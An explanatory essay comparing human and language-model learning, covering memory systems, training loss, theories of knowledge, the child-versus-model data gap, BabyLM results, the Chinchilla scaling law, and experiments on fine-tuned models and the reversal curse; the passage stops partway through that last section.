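# How People and Large Language Models Acquire Knowledge: Likenesses, Differences and What They Mean for Trust

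## How people and language models come to know things

People learn about the world by perceiving it, acting in it, listening to others and reading. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of what it can state by predicting how texts continue. Its developers first train it to do this on an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples and rewards they choose. A ten-year-old and a chatbot would probably both say that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the difference in how the child and the chatbot arrived at that answer should affect how much people trust it.

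### Human memory

Psychologists sort memory by what it holds and for how long. *Working memory* holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. The usual estimate of its capacity, which *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) adopts, is about four "chunks". A chunk can be a complex idea, so a historian can remember 1789 as one chunk, while a small child has to remember four digits.

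*Episodic memory* is a person's memory of particular events, with their time, place and source. *Semantic memory* is general knowledge, which people usually hold without remembering when they learned it. *Context Size and Set Size Effects* gives the example of knowing that the German for "dog" is "Hund", which is semantic, while remembering the moment of learning the word is episodic. The paper also describes how repeated recall can blur the distinction, so that someone who has often recalled a grandmother's gift of a toy dog may now be stating a fact about the event rather than recollecting it.

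Memories of events turn into general knowledge slowly. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, captures an event quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, picks up what many events have in common. Some patients with hippocampal damage lose recent memories but keep old ones, so researchers infer that memories that start in the hippocampus end up in the neocortex, a process that *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* calls "systems consolidation". During rest, the hippocampus repeats patterns of activity from earlier experience, and this replay probably helps consolidation. Memories tend to lose detail in the process but keep the gist. Researchers still dispute whether an old memory ever becomes wholly independent of the hippocampus, according to *Time-dependent memory transformation in hippocampus and neocortex is semantic in nature*.

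Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain divides learning between a fast system and a slow one because a network that takes in arbitrary new facts quickly risks overwriting what it has already learned about the world in general. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* illustrates the division with the example of breakfast, where episodic memory holds what you ate yesterday and semantic memory holds what people typically eat.

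### Training a language model

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, or *weights*, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A model usually has billions of them.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a penalty called the loss:

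$$L = -\ln p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A probability of 1 for the token that really came next gives a loss of zero. A probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident misses cost a lot. The program then works out, for each weight $w$, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves it a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

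Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the loss over many passages before each step, and it repeats the procedure over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, because the answers are already in the text. The loss contains no term for truth, so predicting a false sentence well lowers it just as much as predicting a true one well.

Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text, but not necessarily one that answers questions. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) recounts that the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 was not enough to teach them that an answer should follow a question, so they might rephrase the question instead. OpenAI addressed this through *post-training*, which covers everything after pretraining. One part is *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller,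 chosen set of examples. OpenAI used tens of thousands of instructions with answers that people had written. Another part is *reinforcement learning*. OpenAI built a second model to predict how human raters would score a response, then had the language model produce responses and changed its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now also reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

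All of these stages store information by changing the model's weights, so researchers call them *in-weights learning*. *In-context learning* does not change the weights. Given "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →", a model will usually continue with "purple", having picked up the task from the prompt. This example comes from *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025), which also reports a harder test of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now old models. Each coloured animal had a place on a five-by-five grid, with colour fixing one coordinate and species the other. The prompt gave the places of 9 of the 25 animals, and the models did well at placing the remaining 16. In the human experiment on which the task was based, 47 of 58 participants worked out the unseen places when related examples were presented together.

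Russin and colleagues liken in-context learning to working memory and in-weights learning to slow change in the connections between brain cells. The analogy concerns function more than capacity. The nine models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* scored close to the maximum on memory tasks built for people and showed no sign of a four-chunk limit under ordinary instructions.

The analogy between people and LLMs does not extend to episodic memory. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, point out that LLMs have no memory of events they have lived through, and that ordinary use does not change their weights. A chatbot cannot recall on Tuesday what a user told it on Monday unless other software has saved it and puts it back into the prompt. Engineers call such stores "episodic memory". *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses this as a design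 term and warns that the stored episodes are engineered records, not human recollections.

### One fact, two routes

At dinner, a child's aunt mentions once that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. Working memory holds the sentence while the child makes sense of it, and the hippocampus links the fact to the aunt, the table and the argument about Sydney. For a while the child remembers both the fact and who said it. Later the child comes across the fact again in an atlas or a quiz, and eventually remembers it without remembering the dinner.

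Young children often remember a fact without remembering who taught it to them. Stoyell, Lundquist and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of hippocampal subregion development in the first years of life*, taught 54 children, mostly aged four to six, twelve new facts each, for instance that a group of rhinos is a "crash". A girl on video taught half of the facts and a puppet taught the other half. Nobody told the children beforehand that the teacher would matter, as is usual in everyday life. About a week later, they could give the right answer, or pick it from a list, for 50% of the facts, but they got both the answer and its teacher right for only 21%.

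Now the model. Its training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Suppose, for simplicity, that "Canberra" is a single token, and that after the first five words the model gives it a probability of 0.6, with 0.25 on "Sydney" and the rest scattered. The loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the calculus works out neatly: the update pushes the score for "Canberra" up in proportion to its shortfall, $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and pushes every rival down in proportion to its own probability, so "Sydney" takes the largest cut. After a small change to a great many weights, "Canberra" stands at 0.7 and the loss at $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$. (A rise of 0.1 from one sentence is generous.)

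A training update need not record where a sentence came from. The same words would change the model's weights in the same way whether they appeared in an encyclopedia or a forum post. If someone later asks the model for its source and the prompt contains no document, the model predicts an answer as it would any other text.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this step in real models. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added invented passages to the training text, including one about a government of Mars. They then tracked the probability of key phrases as training went on. The probability jumped just after each passage and fell again as the model trained on other text, but repeating a passage produced a lasting gain. The jump was largest for sentences in their original wording,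 smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, but the pattern helps explain why models are often weak on rare facts, which can fade before they next appear. *LMEnt* (2025), a later study of facts during pretraining, found that frequency does not by itself determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

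So the child does most of the learning from one exposure, while the model learns gradually over many. But a model can also use a fact after a single exposure if the sentence is in its prompt, although it cannot retain the fact once the prompt is gone. And the child's brain may replay a single experience many times. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) describes a simulation in which a store standing in for the hippocampus records events and replays them many times to an LLM standing in for the neocortex. The LLM learns from the replays by predicting the next item, as in pretraining. For recall, the store places the relevant memories in the LLM's prompt. The simulation reproduces some known features of human memory, such as the loss of detail over time. This makes it plausible that brains turn episodes into knowledge through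 prediction, though a simulation cannot establish that they do.

### What "knowledge" means here

Computer scientists use the word "knowledge" freely. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared that usage with philosophers' definitions and found inconsistencies and gaps.

The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used a few cases to show that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In a standard example of the same kind, a person reads the time off a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right. The person has a decent reason for the belief, but it is true only by luck. Many philosophers responded by asking how the belief came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces this idea to Frank Ramsey, who in 1931 required knowledge to come from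 a reliable process, and above all to Alvin Goldman. On Goldman's 1979 account, a belief is justified if the process behind it produces mostly true beliefs. Perception and good reasoning meet this standard, but wishful thinking does not, even when the resulting belief happens to be true.

A working definition of "knowledge" that fits both people and models is mostly true answers produced by a process that tends to yield true ones. Goldman did not say exactly how often the process must yield true answers, only that it must be well above half the time but need not be always. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answered "Canberra" six times in ten and "Sydney" the rest, it would not know the capital.

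Two old objections to reliabilism matter more for chatbots than for people. The first is the generality problem, which is that how reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it. A model may be fairly reliable at "answering questions" while being excellent on capital cities and very poor on the birthdays of obscure people, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is knowledgeable without saying about what. The second is Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who comes to believe that the President is in New York but has no evidence that he has any such power. BonJour argues that Norman's belief is not justified, however good his track record would turn out to be. Someone reading a fluent answer from an unfamiliar model is in a similar position, because the process behind the answer may be excellent but the reader has no grounds yet for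 thinking so.

Goldman's theory is strictly about beliefs, but the working sense drops that requirement because whether models have beliefs is unsettled. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the quickest argument that they do: models reliably name the capital of France, so they know it, and to know something is to believe it. The weak step is from reliably naming the capital to knowing it, since people also learn things from dictionaries, and hardly anyone thinks a dictionary knows those things.

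Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a narrower claim, that a degree of belief can be used to predict a model's answers. They put 16 differently framed questions to models about each of 500 cases in three fields. The medical questions included estimating a patient's chance of kidney disease, deciding whether to order a test, and deciding whether to accept a bet on the result. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%; for weaker models it did much worse. The result has some significance, since a dictionary could not take this test. But Smolin and Wilder conclude only that "belief" is a useful way to predict what capable models do, and they set aside whether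 it is the right account of what a belief is. Comparing how often people and models are right, and when they go wrong, does not require settling that question.

### Three positions

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a debate between people who credit LLMs with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching. Three positions are worth distinguishing on the narrower question of how people and models acquire knowledge and how that knowledge fails. Some are compatible. For example, someone could think that human and model errors look alike because the same principles produce them.

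One position is that models make the same kinds of errors as people, who also misremember, fill gaps and repeat falsehoods. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this view, since models made human-like mistakes when they had to recognise words from a list but almost none when they had to recall them. A second position is that the two processes differ in kind, so equal scores can hide different processes. Lappin (2026) argues this for language in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. A third is that people and models follow shared principles and differ because they learn under different conditions. Russin and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that people and neural networks may share some principles of learning, but they leave open whether brain structure or experience explains why people learn better when related examples are grouped together.

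## A child's hundred million words and a model's trillions

A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour, by ear and by eye, and is awake for sixteen hours a day will have met about 210 million words by the age of 18:

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million}$$

The hourly rate is an estimate by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a model it released in 2026, on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so that is roughly 25 trillion words, or 120,000 for every word the 18-year-old has encountered. Reading them all at 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, would take about 290,000 years.

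Patel himself calls the gap "close to a million fold". He puts the training sets of the strongest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and only the top of that range gives a million. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, arrived at three to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. His models were smaller eaters: GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, on about a trillion. His range is wide partly because childhoods differ. A child in talkative surroundings may hear a million words a month, and a child in quiet ones a tenth of that. Setting Frank's estimates for people against V4-Pro moves the whole range up:

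| Person | Words met so far | V4-Pro's training words for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old from quiet surroundings, not counting reading | 30 million | 830,000 |
| 18-year-old at 2,000 words an hour | 210 million | 120,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 62,000 |

The first row may matter most. Frank points out that a child who hears much less language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

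The breadth of what a model learns explains some of the ratio. V4-Pro's training text includes scientific papers, technical reports and many languages, and no 18-year-old knows all of that. Patel replies that teaching a model new skills remains expensive even after its broad training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have. This is a fair point about in-weights learning, but it is weaker for in-context learning, since a capable model can often use an unfamiliar notation after reading its manual in the prompt.

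### A model on a child's budget

Training a model on only as many words as a child hears takes most of the breadth out of the comparison. Since 2023 the organisers of BabyLM, an annual contest, have set entrants this task. The main track allows 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have heard, and a smaller one allows 10 million. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) traces these limits to an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year. (Patel's rate works out at nearly 12 million a year, so his count probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.)

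Entrants take a grammar test called BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one point, as in "The boxes by the door are heavy" and "The boxes by the door is heavy". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from the first three rounds and several related studies. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and pooling a group's answers raises the score to 96%.

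That is not a large shortfall. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. The differences are bigger on EWoK, a test of elementary world knowledge. Guessing again scores 50%, and most of the 2025 entries scored below 58%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its model had the best score in the 100-million-word track of the 2026 round, 59.5%.

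In-context learning is also largely missing. The organisers wanted to replace some tests that require fine-tuning with tests that only require a prompt, but gave up because models of this size could not learn reliably from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By the count above, that is nine to eighteen times the number of words a person encounters by 18. So a model can learn most of basic English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, and it seems to use much of the remaining text to learn about the world and to become able to learn new tasks from a prompt.

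Four rounds of competition have not changed this picture much. The most successful entrants have generally altered the model's architecture or its training task. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both by predicting the next token and by filling in blanks. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track put more of the blanks on words that were hard for the model to predict. It scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT that the organisers trained for comparison. A diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with many words missing, won the 100-million-word track with 58.4, but the previous year's method scored higher, at 63.0.

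The 2026 round has produced gains of a similar size. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word leaderboard on 8 September. Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research on its own, developed the model, which beat the best rival from another team by less than half a point on an average of nine measures. The ten leading models listed in the paper scored between 67 and 73% on BLiMP. On a test of everyday physical sense they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5.

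A new track for English, Dutch and Chinese has seen a larger improvement. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used an existing language model to shorten the English training text, cutting filler such as "uh" and "you know", and then to translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Their entry scored 50.2, against 38.9 for the organisers' baseline, and ranked first when they submitted it. Preparing the text accounted for about nine of the eleven points gained. But the existing model had itself learned from far more than 100 million words, so some of what it knew may have reached the small model through its choices about what to keep. This somewhat resembles childhood, since a parent who simplifies a sentence for a toddler has also had a long education.

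The training text is generally less childlike than the contest's name suggests. Bazin and colleagues estimate that only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text in 2024 was transcribed speech and 10% was speech to children. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no speech to children. Bazin and colleagues also found that childlike text has mixed effects. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, while in another study a childlike mixture worked better than Wikipedia.

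Models also differ from children in how often they can repeat the same text. In the first two rounds, entrants could let a model reread its text without limit. The organisers now cap total reading at ten times the word limit, which still lets a model in the main track process a billion words, nearly five times the 18-year-old's total. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that they judged hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child and wanted teams without large computers to be able to compete.

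### Evolution as earlier training

A common reply to this comparison is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a baby's brain, while a model starts from random numbers. On this view, pretraining may be the model's version of evolution.

Patel answers by pointing to the size of the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2% coding for proteins. The 3-gigabyte figure is generous because it allows a full byte for each of three billion DNA letters. There are only four possible letters, so each needs just two bits, and the genome fits in about 750 megabytes. DeepSeek says V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about 2,000 times as much space as the genome, so evolution cannot have handed down anything like a trained model's weights.

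Evolution could still have handed down a good way of learning, which takes much less space. The code that specifies a model's architecture and training procedure is tiny compared with the trained weights. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the right learning settings and the right things for a brain to optimise. Frank mentions another possibility, that infants are born with some "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. The genome's few hundred megabytes have ample room for that, so the genome argument rules out inherited weights but not a strong inherited head start.

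A video game experiment gives some idea of how much a head start helps. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) had adults play a simple platform game, which took them under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys and monsters, the game took more than twenty minutes. Adults learn new games quickly in large part because they already know what things in games tend to do. The experiment cannot separate what players inherited from what they learned in childhood, though they surely learned to recognise a key.

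### Sights and sounds

Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels by adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total were 100 billion, V4-Pro's 33 trillion would be only 330 times as large. Of the common explanations, only this one shrinks the gap so much simply by counting differently.

The objection is that blind people and deaf people lack a large part of this stream and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Most of the raw data comes through the eyes, so if quantity made people quick learners, blind people should be much slower. They are not, and they even know a good deal about colour. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in fewer words than hearing people do. That is less convincing, because a deaf child of signing parents may get as much language as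 any other child. The argument shows that no particular sense is essential for general intelligence. Its more basic limit is that it doesn't cover a learner with only text, because someone who cannot see still hears, touches and acts.

Some evidence suggests that a neural network can learn what some words mean from a small amount of the right sensory data. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video with speech covered about 1% of his waking time. They trained a neural network to match the video images with what people were saying at that moment, then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had no built-in grammar or concept of an object. But it learned only a small set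 of words for visible things, and the recordings had an advantage over random video because the child had pointed the camera at whatever interested him.

For two years, BabyLM's organisers also ran a track in which half the training words came with images, and Gul and colleagues report that no entry beat the organisers' own baseline. This is weak evidence that sensory experience doesn't help with learning language. The 2025 round drew only one entry in that track, and entrants received images that another network had already processed, which may have held the models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's experience of hearing people talk about the things around them.

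### Choosing what to learn, and from whom

Children partly choose their own data. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared them to scientists, who form theories about how things work and then test them. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz observed preschoolers doing something like this in a 2007 experiment. They showed each child a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some children saw what each lever did on its own. Others saw both levers always pressed together, so they couldn't tell which lever raised which toy. Then the researchers brought out a new box and let the children play. Those who had seen how the first box worked mostly played with the new one, while those who still had something to learn about the first box spent longer on it.

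A learner who looks for the evidence they are missing needs fewer examples than one who learns from whatever they are given. A model in pretraining cannot choose what it reads, so if the next passage contains nothing new, it cannot skip ahead or ask a question.

Caroline Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing language*, argue that children build language through their senses, their own actions and exchanges with people who respond to them. Adults often name what a child is already looking at, which removes much of the guesswork about what the word refers to.

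Developers can give models some of this. In 2025 BabyLM had a track in which a small model could learn from a larger one. The winning team had their model write endings to stories, and used a Llama model's grades for coherence, readability and creativity as rewards. Their model scored 37.6 overall, against 37.3 for the organisers' baseline, and no entry in the track outperformed the models that had only read text. Reinforcement learning also lets large models act and see the outcome, but they need more practice than people do. Patel notes that a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. Acting therefore does not make a learner efficient by itself. The preschoolers also had a sense of which lever to try next, whereas in reinforcement learning developers usually pick the tasks.

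The case for social teaching has a difficulty too, because cultures differ greatly in how much adults talk to small children. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them but still learn to talk. They also cite evidence that for children learning English, speech addressed to them matters a great deal and overheard speech matters little. Perhaps being spoken to speeds up learning but isn't necessary for it.

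### Is grammar innate?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they already had part of it. His followers call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that one makes a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules work here, but applying the first to "The dog that is barking is hungry" produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

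Children hardly ever make that mistake. If they also hardly ever hear the kind of sentence that would show it to be wrong, something else must guide them to the right rule. Chomsky proposed a Universal Grammar, a set of inborn constraints on what a human language can be like. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that such sentences are more common than Chomsky supposed, and other critics hold that a general ability to find patterns could guide children to the rule.

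Large language models have no built-in grammar and form such questions easily, so in 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi declared Chomsky's approach refuted. But Chomsky's argument is about what a learner can get from a child's few million words, and a model's success after training on trillions doesn't refute it.

Models trained on about as many words as a child hears are the relevant test, and they do poorly. Yedetore and colleagues (2023), as described by Bazin and colleagues, trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversation with children and found that neither reliably followed the main-clause rule. GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test built from the constructions that Chomsky's followers usually cite, and barely beat chance at forming questions. Models trained on 50 million words of the same kind of text failed at questions in much the same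 way, whereas children reach adult-like grammar at about five, after roughly that many words.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that such models have neither refuted nor proved the argument. The small models differ from children in nearly every respect discussed so far, so we cannot conclude that they fail because they lack a Universal Grammar. A future network with a general preference for nested structure might also succeed without any rules specific to language.

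Even if Chomsky is right, innate grammar would explain only a modest part of the data gap. BabyLM models score within ten points of individual people on ordinary grammar. They do barely better than chance on elementary facts about the world, and nobody thinks Universal Grammar contains those facts.

### Replaying the day

The hippocampus replays experiences during rest, so counting each word once may understate how much training a person gets. BabyLM's organisers used a version of this argument in 2024 to justify letting models reread their training text without limit, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for it.

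Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on the same text up to four times lowers its loss almost as much as using new text each time. With more repetitions, the benefit fades. Even if we generously count every word a person hears as ten to allow for replay in the brain, the 18-year-old's 210 million words become 2.1 billion, and V4-Pro still has 12,000 times as many. BabyLM models already train on their text ten times and have not caught up. Replay may work better than rereading, for instance by recombining memories or picking out the important ones. The advantage would then come from how the brain practises, which a count of repetitions would not measure.

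### Brain size and the Chinchilla law

The human brain has around 100 trillion connections between cells. If each counts as one parameter, which is a very rough comparison, the brain is about 60 times larger than V4-Pro. Larger models learn more from the same text, so size might seem to explain why a child needs far fewer words.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how size and data trade off. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it, predicts the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

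$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.34 and $b$ at 0.28.

Training cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. On a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means giving it about 1% less text. The first change shrinks the size penalty by about $a$ per cent of itself, and the second raises the data penalty by about $b$ per cent of itself. At the best split these cancel:

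$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{A}{N^{a}} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The two penalties together therefore come to $(1 + b/a)$ times the data penalty. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, $D'$, whose data penalty equals the old total:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = 1.82^{\,3.57} \approx 8.5$$

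An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text, which would reduce the gap between model and child from a factor of 120,000 to about 14,000. With both exponents at 0.3, the text needed would fall by a factor of ten, the figure Patel gives.

The calculation assumes that developers split their budget optimally for training. But they often choose a smaller model and more text, because a small model costs less to run afterwards. The size penalty is then larger, so extra parameters would help more. If the size penalty were twice the data penalty, unlimited parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of $3^{1/b}$, or about 50, which would still leave a gap of more than 2,000-fold.

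When a model learns from only as much text as a child might encounter, extra parameters can do harm. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models with between 13 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, going over the text ten times. Larger models always fitted the training text better, but with the smallest amounts of text they eventually did worse on tests, because they had begun to fit accidents of that particular text. Grammar scores levelled off early as models grew, while knowledge of things' properties, such as those of animals, kept improving with size at 50 and 100 million words. The researchers had some success running the same block of parameters many times over each passage, which gives a model more computation without adding parameters. With 10 million words, this beat ordinary models,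 but by only about a point on average.

The Chinchilla law cannot establish that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", as Patel infers from it, though this may well be true. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law's constants to one family of networks learning to predict one kind of text, and another kind of learner could have quite different constants. The exponent $b$ matters especially, because halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text when $b$ is 0.28 but only four times as much when it is 0.5.

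Nobody has measured these constants for people, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the law concerns loss at predicting the next token. People are worse at that than even fairly small language models, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 when they tested both on the same task. A ten-year-old would be worse than GPT-2 at guessing the next word of a web page, but can learn a board game that GPT-2 could not. The Chinchilla law gives good reason to doubt that enlarging today's models will reduce the text they need to a child's hundred million words, but it puts no lower limit on how much a differently built learner would need.

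## Teaching people and models the same ranking

We can learn little from word counts about what a learner does with one new sentence. Researchers can't put a person through pretraining, but fine-tuning is small enough to repeat with volunteers. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland taught people and three language models the same facts about who was better at chess among Einstein, Elvis Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. The names were familiar, but the researchers had made up the rankings, so no learner could already know the answers.

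During the lessons, learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and marked each one true or false. The four neighbouring pairs always appeared in the same order, once with "better" and once with "worse", making eight statements. The test covered all ten possible pairs in both orders and with both words, forty statements in all. Some reversed what the learner had seen ("Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln"). Others required combining facts. If Lincoln is better than Einstein and Einstein is better than Kennedy, then Lincoln is better than Kennedy. A learner who remembered the eight statements and guessed the rest would score 60% on average.

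Han and McClelland recruited 72 people in the United States and took them through the eight statements twenty times, with feedback after each answer and arithmetic questions in between. They analysed the 54 who got at least 80% right in the last four rounds. They also tested DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B in two versions of the task. In one, they fine-tuned the models on the statements for 75 rounds. In the other, they did not change the weights and kept the statements, with their answers, in the prompt.

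Models given the statements in the prompt passed 90% within two rounds, while people took about ten and fine-tuned models took 35. The 35 is a rough figure because fine-tuning speed depends on settings such as the learning rate, which the researchers picked from a small search. By the end, the fine-tuned models got every learned statement right, and people got about 97% right.

On the test, the order reversed and people outscored the fine-tuned models. When the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, people scored 90% and the models 79%. When it put Presley above Einstein, people scored 86% and the models 73%. Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations sway models more than people, since only the models' drop was statistically reliable. For fine-tuning, this is weak evidence, because the two drops are nearly the same size and a drop is easier to detect with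 180 fine-tuning runs than with 54 people.

The result is much starker for reversed statements, on which fine-tuned models performed at chance. A model that always accepted "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" did no better than guessing on "Einstein is worse at chess than Lincoln". The models did somewhat better on chained comparisons, especially between the top and bottom of the ranking, perhaps because the top figure wins every comparison and the bottom figure loses every one.

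### Making a list unasked

After the test, the researchers asked participants to write down the full ranking and say how much they had kept it in mind. Of the 54, 37 said they had relied on it "quite a bit" or "a great deal" during the test, and 29 said the same about the learning stage, though nobody had told them to. These "rankers" scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered reversed and chained statements about as fast as learned ones. That makes sense if they were looking up positions in a list, since someone who has "Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt" in mind finds all the questions about equally hard.

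The other participants took longer over reversed statements and short chains, as if they were recalling the relevant statements and working out the answer on the spot. The groupings are based on participants' descriptions of their own thinking, and some may have overstated how much they used a ranking because they had just written one out. But the response times fit the groupings well.

When the prompt contained all the statements in jumbled order, the models did worse than people, even when asked to reason first. Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 70B the finished list instead. It answered almost perfectly, and wrote about the same amount of reasoning whether two figures were neighbours or far apart. When they gave it only the statements relevant to each question, it did about as well as people, but wrote more for longer chains. So the model could use a list it was given, but didn't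 make one from the statements. This may be the most out-of-date part of the experiment, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering.

### The reversal curse

The failure on reversed statements was already well known. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then complete the sentence when given the name. But when given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts.

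Next-token prediction explains most of this. Call the name $A$ and the description $B$. The sentence puts the name first, so training raises $P(B \mid A)$, the probability of the description given the name. The reversed question needs $P(A \mid B)$, and probability theory ties the two together:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The description fits nobody else, so nearly all of $P(B)$ comes from cases where the name is $A$. The numerator and denominator are then almost equal, and $P(A \mid B)$ should be close to 1. A perfectly consistent predictor that had learned to give the description from the name would therefore also be able to give the name from the description. But training does not force a network to be consistent across prompts. The updates correct the predictions the network makes during training, and these never include predicting Daphne Barrington's name from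 her film.

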